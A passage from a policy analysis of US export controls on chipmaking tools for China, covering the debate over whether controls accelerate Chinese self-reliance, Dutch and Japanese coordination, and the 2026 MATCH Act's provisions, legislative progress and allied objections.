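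IFP's timetable has held up less well. In December 2025 it wrote that Huawei planned no chip to match Nvidia's 2024 H200 before the fourth quarter of 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that, at a September 2026 event, Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. Huawei also admitted at the event that its supply could not keep up with demand.

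### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

IFP's estimates assume that the US and its allies keep and strengthen the tool controls. Critics reply that the controls push China to replace foreign suppliers sooner. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report with a similar finding.

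Part of this dispute is about AI timelines. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, summarises the technology writer Ben Thompson as arguing that if the important advances in AI take ten years or more, China will have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. It also quotes Dylan Patel as expecting the restrictions to lead to China winning in the long run, unless AI does something decisive in the short run. Patel nonetheless calls for stricter enforcement in his study for SemiAnalysis, which is consistent with thinking that the short run may matter most.

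The best evidence for the objection is how Huawei changed after 2022. Patel and colleagues report that its spending on chipmaking tools rose from almost nothing that year to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion. AEI presents a 28 nm immersion machine, which SMIC has adapted for 7 nm work, as an exported tool that got past the controls. But the article in AEI's endnote is about China's first domestically made immersion machine, which no ban on foreign sales would have stopped.

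IFP replies that China's government wants self-sufficiency whatever the US does. Chinese regulators banned purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, after the US agreed to allow limited sales, and China restricts American chips in critical infrastructure. The Made in China 2025 plan, which aimed to make the country a leader in semiconductors, dates from 2015, well before the main controls.

This is convincing about Beijing's aims, but IFP was answering the argument for selling AI chips to China, and its reply is weaker when applied to tools. How fast Chinese toolmakers improve depends on their customers as well as on the government. A fab that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its yield on an untested Chinese one. Controls take away that choice and give Chinese toolmakers paying customers who can report what goes wrong. The controls probably speed up self-reliance somewhat,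 even if it was always Beijing's goal.

Judging by market shares, the effect seems to vary a great deal by type of tool. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, according to McGuire, and Tom's Hardware reported record revenues for them in 2025. Lithography has changed much less since 2019, when Dutch and Japanese companies had almost the whole market, according to CSIS. In 2025, IFP found that China still had no share of the market for immersion DUV machines, or even for less advanced DUV machines.

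That test is flawed because Chinese fabs could still buy ASML's older immersion machines, so they had less need of a domestic one. EUV is a better test because China has had no access to it since 2019. China's reported prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030, and a delay of more than ten years supports the case for controls. The objection is therefore stronger against a ban on nearly all tools, such as McGuire's, than against one limited to immersion lithography.

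Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including imported, smuggled and rented chips, so the ratios are much smaller than IFP's ratios for new production. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 3 times if it grows well. With strict enforcement, the lead reaches 12 times in 2027. In 2030 it is 17 times with slow Chinese growth or 5 times with good growth, as noted earlier.

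If the critics are entirely right that strict controls cause the fast growth in Chinese production and that looser ones would have avoided it, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would have given the United States a larger lead only for a few years around 2027. Rhodium modelled controls on chips and computing power rather than on tools. Tighter tool controls are meant to keep Chinese production on the slower path, but whether they could do so depends heavily on ASML and Tokyo Electron, and so on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

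## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same rules

Tool controls fail if one country stops selling and companies in another take the orders. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem, because even governments that share US concerns about China don't want to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

A hypothetical example shows why each government waits. Suppose Chinese fabs want $1 billion of etching machines, and an American and a Japanese company could each supply all of them. If both governments allow sales, each company earns $500 million. If only one does, its company earns the full $1 billion and China still gets every machine. If both refuse, neither company earns anything, but China gets no machines, an outcome we can suppose each government values at $600 million. Both governments are then better off if both refuse than if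 both allow sales. But each does better by allowing sales, whatever the other does. It gets $1 billion instead of $600 million if the other refuses, and $500 million instead of nothing if the other allows sales. A penalty of more than $500 million for allowing sales would make refusing the better choice in both cases.

Suppose one government values denial at only $300 million. It would consider itself worse off under a joint refusal than if everyone kept selling, so promising that others will also refuse wouldn't persuade it. Washington would have to convince it that the danger is greater than it thinks, pay it, or force it.

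The United States and Japan face a coordination problem in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research. The problem is much weaker in immersion lithography, where no American company sells a machine and ASML's only rival is Nikon. The Dutch could deny China most immersion machines almost alone, as they did with EUV machines. Their resistance to going further seems to come more from disagreement about whether tighter restrictions are worth the drawbacks, and about who should decide, than from the coordination problem.

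### Persuasion, American jurisdiction and tariffs

The United States used persuasion to obtain the EUV refusal in 2019 and the understanding of January 2023. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, BIS could apply American law to Dutch and Japanese tools without negotiating. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined the two approaches. The United States would first encourage allies to follow its controls and not to "backfill", meaning to supply what American companies may not. If allies backfilled anyway, it would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country's goods because of its dealings with a third country.

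Tariffs are a poor way to get allies to adopt the same rules. CNAS points out that allies have already been through sweeping tariffs and sudden reversals, so they have some reason to doubt that concessions on chipmaking tools would bring lasting tariff relief. The MATCH Act relies on American jurisdiction and contains no tariffs. IFP endorsed the bill without discussing how hard to press allies. In October 2025, it recommended working with them.

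### The MATCH Act as introduced

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the US House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill of the same name on 13 April.

The House bill would put a tool under country-wide control if China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make it in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It also names some tools for control regardless of their performance. These include all immersion DUV machines, so the older models would lose the more lenient treatment they get under Dutch rules. The bill also names cobalt deposition tools, which make the vertical connections in HBM, and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and matter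 most for storage memory.

Other restrictions would apply to particular plants. SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, China's leading maker of storage memory, would lose access to everything American law can reach, including ordinary tools and spare parts. So would other advanced fabs in China, unless a foreign company already owns and runs them. The sponsors' summary, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), mentions only the five chipmakers, but the House text also covers every Chinese toolmaker. Including the toolmakers would close the gap in component sales that McGuire described.

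American officials would start negotiating on the day of enactment. Within 150 days they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted these controls or others "having the same practical effect". They would have to impose American controls on the exports of any country that hadn't. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. They could lift the American controls once a country aligned, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that it had weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

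Much of the legal framework already exists. For countries that don't match U.S. controls, BIS could end the exemption from its December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools. It could also restrict American parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds DUV light sources in San Diego, for example, and BIS could forbid their use in any machine bound for a Chinese fab.

Servicing is legally harder for BIS to restrict because the engineer and the spare part may both be Dutch, and the machine may have left the Netherlands lawfully years ago. BIS would need to claim jurisdiction over the machine itself or find that someone had since used it to break American rules.

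### Changes since April

Baumgartner rewrote the bill within three weeks. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies more time and officials more discretion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

| | Introduced, 2 April | Baumgartner's substitute | Press reports, December |
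|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Sales to targeted plants | Denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required | US permission required |

The deadline matters because Chinese buyers can stockpile while governments negotiate. If ASML kept shipping immersion machines to China at the 2024 rate of 90 a year, it would ship about 37 in 150 days and 59 in 240 days. The current rate may well be lower, since 2024 was an exceptional year for stockpiling.

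The substitute also lets the agencies decide more of the target list. It suggests that they examine components such as light sources, lasers, optics and power generators. That could bring in Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. Cryogenic etching is not among the suggestions, but the agencies could still include it if they find that China has no comparable tool. Their decision matters to YMTC as a buyer and to Lam Research and Tokyo Electron as sellers.

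A new clause also gives American toolmakers some protection by providing that nothing in the act directs the agencies to impose controls that allies don't match in practice. The substitute names General Prohibition 10, the existing rule that McGuire wanted BIS to use, as one way to control servicing.

The substitute dropped the instruction to deny servicing licences, but it would still have the agencies certify that officials review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase directly follows a clause setting a presumption of denial for sales. If it refers to that presumption, officials would still refuse most servicing applications.

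In December, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah described a similar change as a limited win for toolmakers (*الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, 2026). Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, while an earlier version would have banned such servicing. Faisal (2026) gives the same account in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* and puts the deadline at 150 days. Either negotiators restored the original deadline or the figure comes from the original bill.

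### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 7 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

That plan took shape in July, when senators prepared to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to a package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The administration had not taken a public position. Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill, because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. By mid-October the full House had passed its version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text.

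The push gained strength in November for reasons mostly unrelated to chipmaking tools. After a spying scandal connected with Nvidia, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval the negotiators needed, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. The bills were by then past the stage at which the White House usually presses for final changes. That matters because Nvidia, with White House support, had helped keep a different chip bill out of the previous year's defence package.

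Both chambers still had to pass the final text. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass it without delay. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was going to Washington that week to try to stop the new restrictions on ASML, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

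### The allies' objections

Dutch ministers object above all to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. They were already lobbying in June, when *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported the cabinet's second round of talks in Washington within a short period. In November the government formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and economic risk (*Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, IO+, 2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

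Prime Minister Rob Jetten added on 4 December that the bill was extraordinarily unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He said the cabinet would write to Congress and that Europe must be able to decide its own economic future, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). His objection about sovereignty would still apply under the softer rule on servicing, because unless the Dutch government adopted matching controls, an American official would still decide whether a Dutch engineer could repair a Dutch machine in Shanghai.

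Jetten's claim that the bill is unnecessary is harder to defend. Existing Dutch rules let ASML service machines at fabs that American engineers had to leave, and stopping this is one of the bill's main aims. The existing rules are enough only if that servicing adds little to China's output of advanced chips.

The Dutch parliament made a different argument in its own letter to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is supposed to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. The concern may be that restrictions speed up China's own toolmaking. CNAS argues that sales and servicing do so too, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign machines. That is a fair point about servicing, but a ban would still give Chinese toolmakers an advantage.

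ASML has a lot of money at stake in China, but it could now bear the loss more easily. The company expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). That is half the roughly 40% that McGuire gave for the major toolmakers a year earlier. ASML's third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion, and at that pace a fifth of its sales would be about €9 billion a year. IO+ estimates that the bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion, which would mean losing most of its Chinese business.

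Sjoerdsma went further and said that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. But the bill as introduced exempts existing foreign-owned fabs from its country-wide controls, so Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants could remain ASML customers.

CNAS considers the loss manageable because demand for AI chips is growing so quickly elsewhere. ASML's quarterly profit, which more than doubled in a year to €5 billion, supports this view. But new customers can replace lost sales of new machines more easily than lost servicing work, because the machines that need servicing are already in China.

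Little has been reported about the Japanese government's official view. Its 2023 rules avoid naming China, which suggests that it prefers to tighten controls without a public confrontation. But Tokyo Electron gets about twice as large a share of its revenue from China as ASML now does, so the government's reticence is weak evidence of agreement.

The Dutch have tried to make this a European dispute. Sjoerdsma, who is coordinating with Brussels, argues that every EU country has a stake in the bill, and Jetten says several European countries have offered solidarity. In July, Beijing denounced the restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Possible Chinese retaliation, already a concern in the 2023 talks, gives allies another reason not to move first.

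### Who bears the cost

The bill's supporters argue that the current arrangement is unfair to American companies. In the sponsors' release, Ricketts says it "puts American companies last", and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation accuses foreign suppliers of free riding. The House committee's figures on the business that moved to ASML and Tokyo Electron support this complaint.

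This is a good argument for equal rules, but it doesn't show how strict they should be. Washington could also make the rules equal by letting American companies sell more. The case for raising allied rules to the American standard depends on the security argument. Under the bill, American toolmakers would lose some Chinese sales too.

Allies also have a complaint about fairness. CNAS concedes that Washington is asking their companies to give up Chinese revenue while American chip companies can still sell some AI chips there, and argues that the United States should tighten its chip controls too. The defence bill would partly do this through the AI Overwatch Act, one of its two chip bills, which would stop Nvidia from selling chips as advanced as its Blackwell generation to China. But Faisal reports that this ban would last at least 18 months, whereas the MATCH Act as introduced would run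 for five years. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask for the two to last equally long. Nvidia also still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the quarter ending in October.

### Whether pressure brings alignment

Past cases suggest that allies will more readily restrict the same machines as the United States than make the same licensing decisions. Within four months of the American rules of October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls, but their own rules left out most servicing and many components.

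The closest precedent for the MATCH Act came in October 2023, when BIS brought a class of older immersion machines under American law. Eleven months later the Dutch government imposed its own licence requirement on the same class. A government that wants to keep control has an obvious reason to replace a foreign licence with its own, though the order of events doesn't prove that American pressure caused the Dutch decision. Even with that requirement in place, the Dutch were still licensing some sales of one of these models in November 2025, according to Ball.

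Persuasion without a deadline worked less well for servicing. ASML was still servicing chipmaking tools in China more than a year and a half after the Biden administration pressed the Dutch to stop it.

The MATCH Act has so far led to protest letters and ministerial visits rather than new Dutch controls. This is weak evidence of what would happen after enactment, because the Dutch have no reason to concede while Congress might still weaken or drop the bill. They also have reason to doubt the administration's resolve, since BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce with China. CNAS argues that such mixed signals make export controls look negotiable.

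A statutory deadline would make the threat more credible, because the agencies would have to act once the deadline passed. But they would still judge whether an ally's rules had "the same practical effect", and an administration that wanted to avoid a fight could accept fairly weak rules. Baumgartner's substitute is meant to limit this by counting lenient licensing as a reason to reimpose American controls, but American officials would need to know which licenses the Dutch and Japanese were approving.

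CNAS thinks the diplomatic strain is justified and that one more dispute is unlikely to break these alliances. It may be right about the alliances, but each time Washington uses an American part to control a foreign machine, foreign toolmakers have more reason to stop buying American parts. ASML can't quickly replace its San Diego light sources, so the threat is strong now, but it would probably weaken with repeated use.

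If the bill passes, the Netherlands and Japan will probably adopt controls that resemble the American ones, if only to keep control over licensing. Individual licences would then be harder to agree on, especially those for servicing machines that can make both older and advanced chips.
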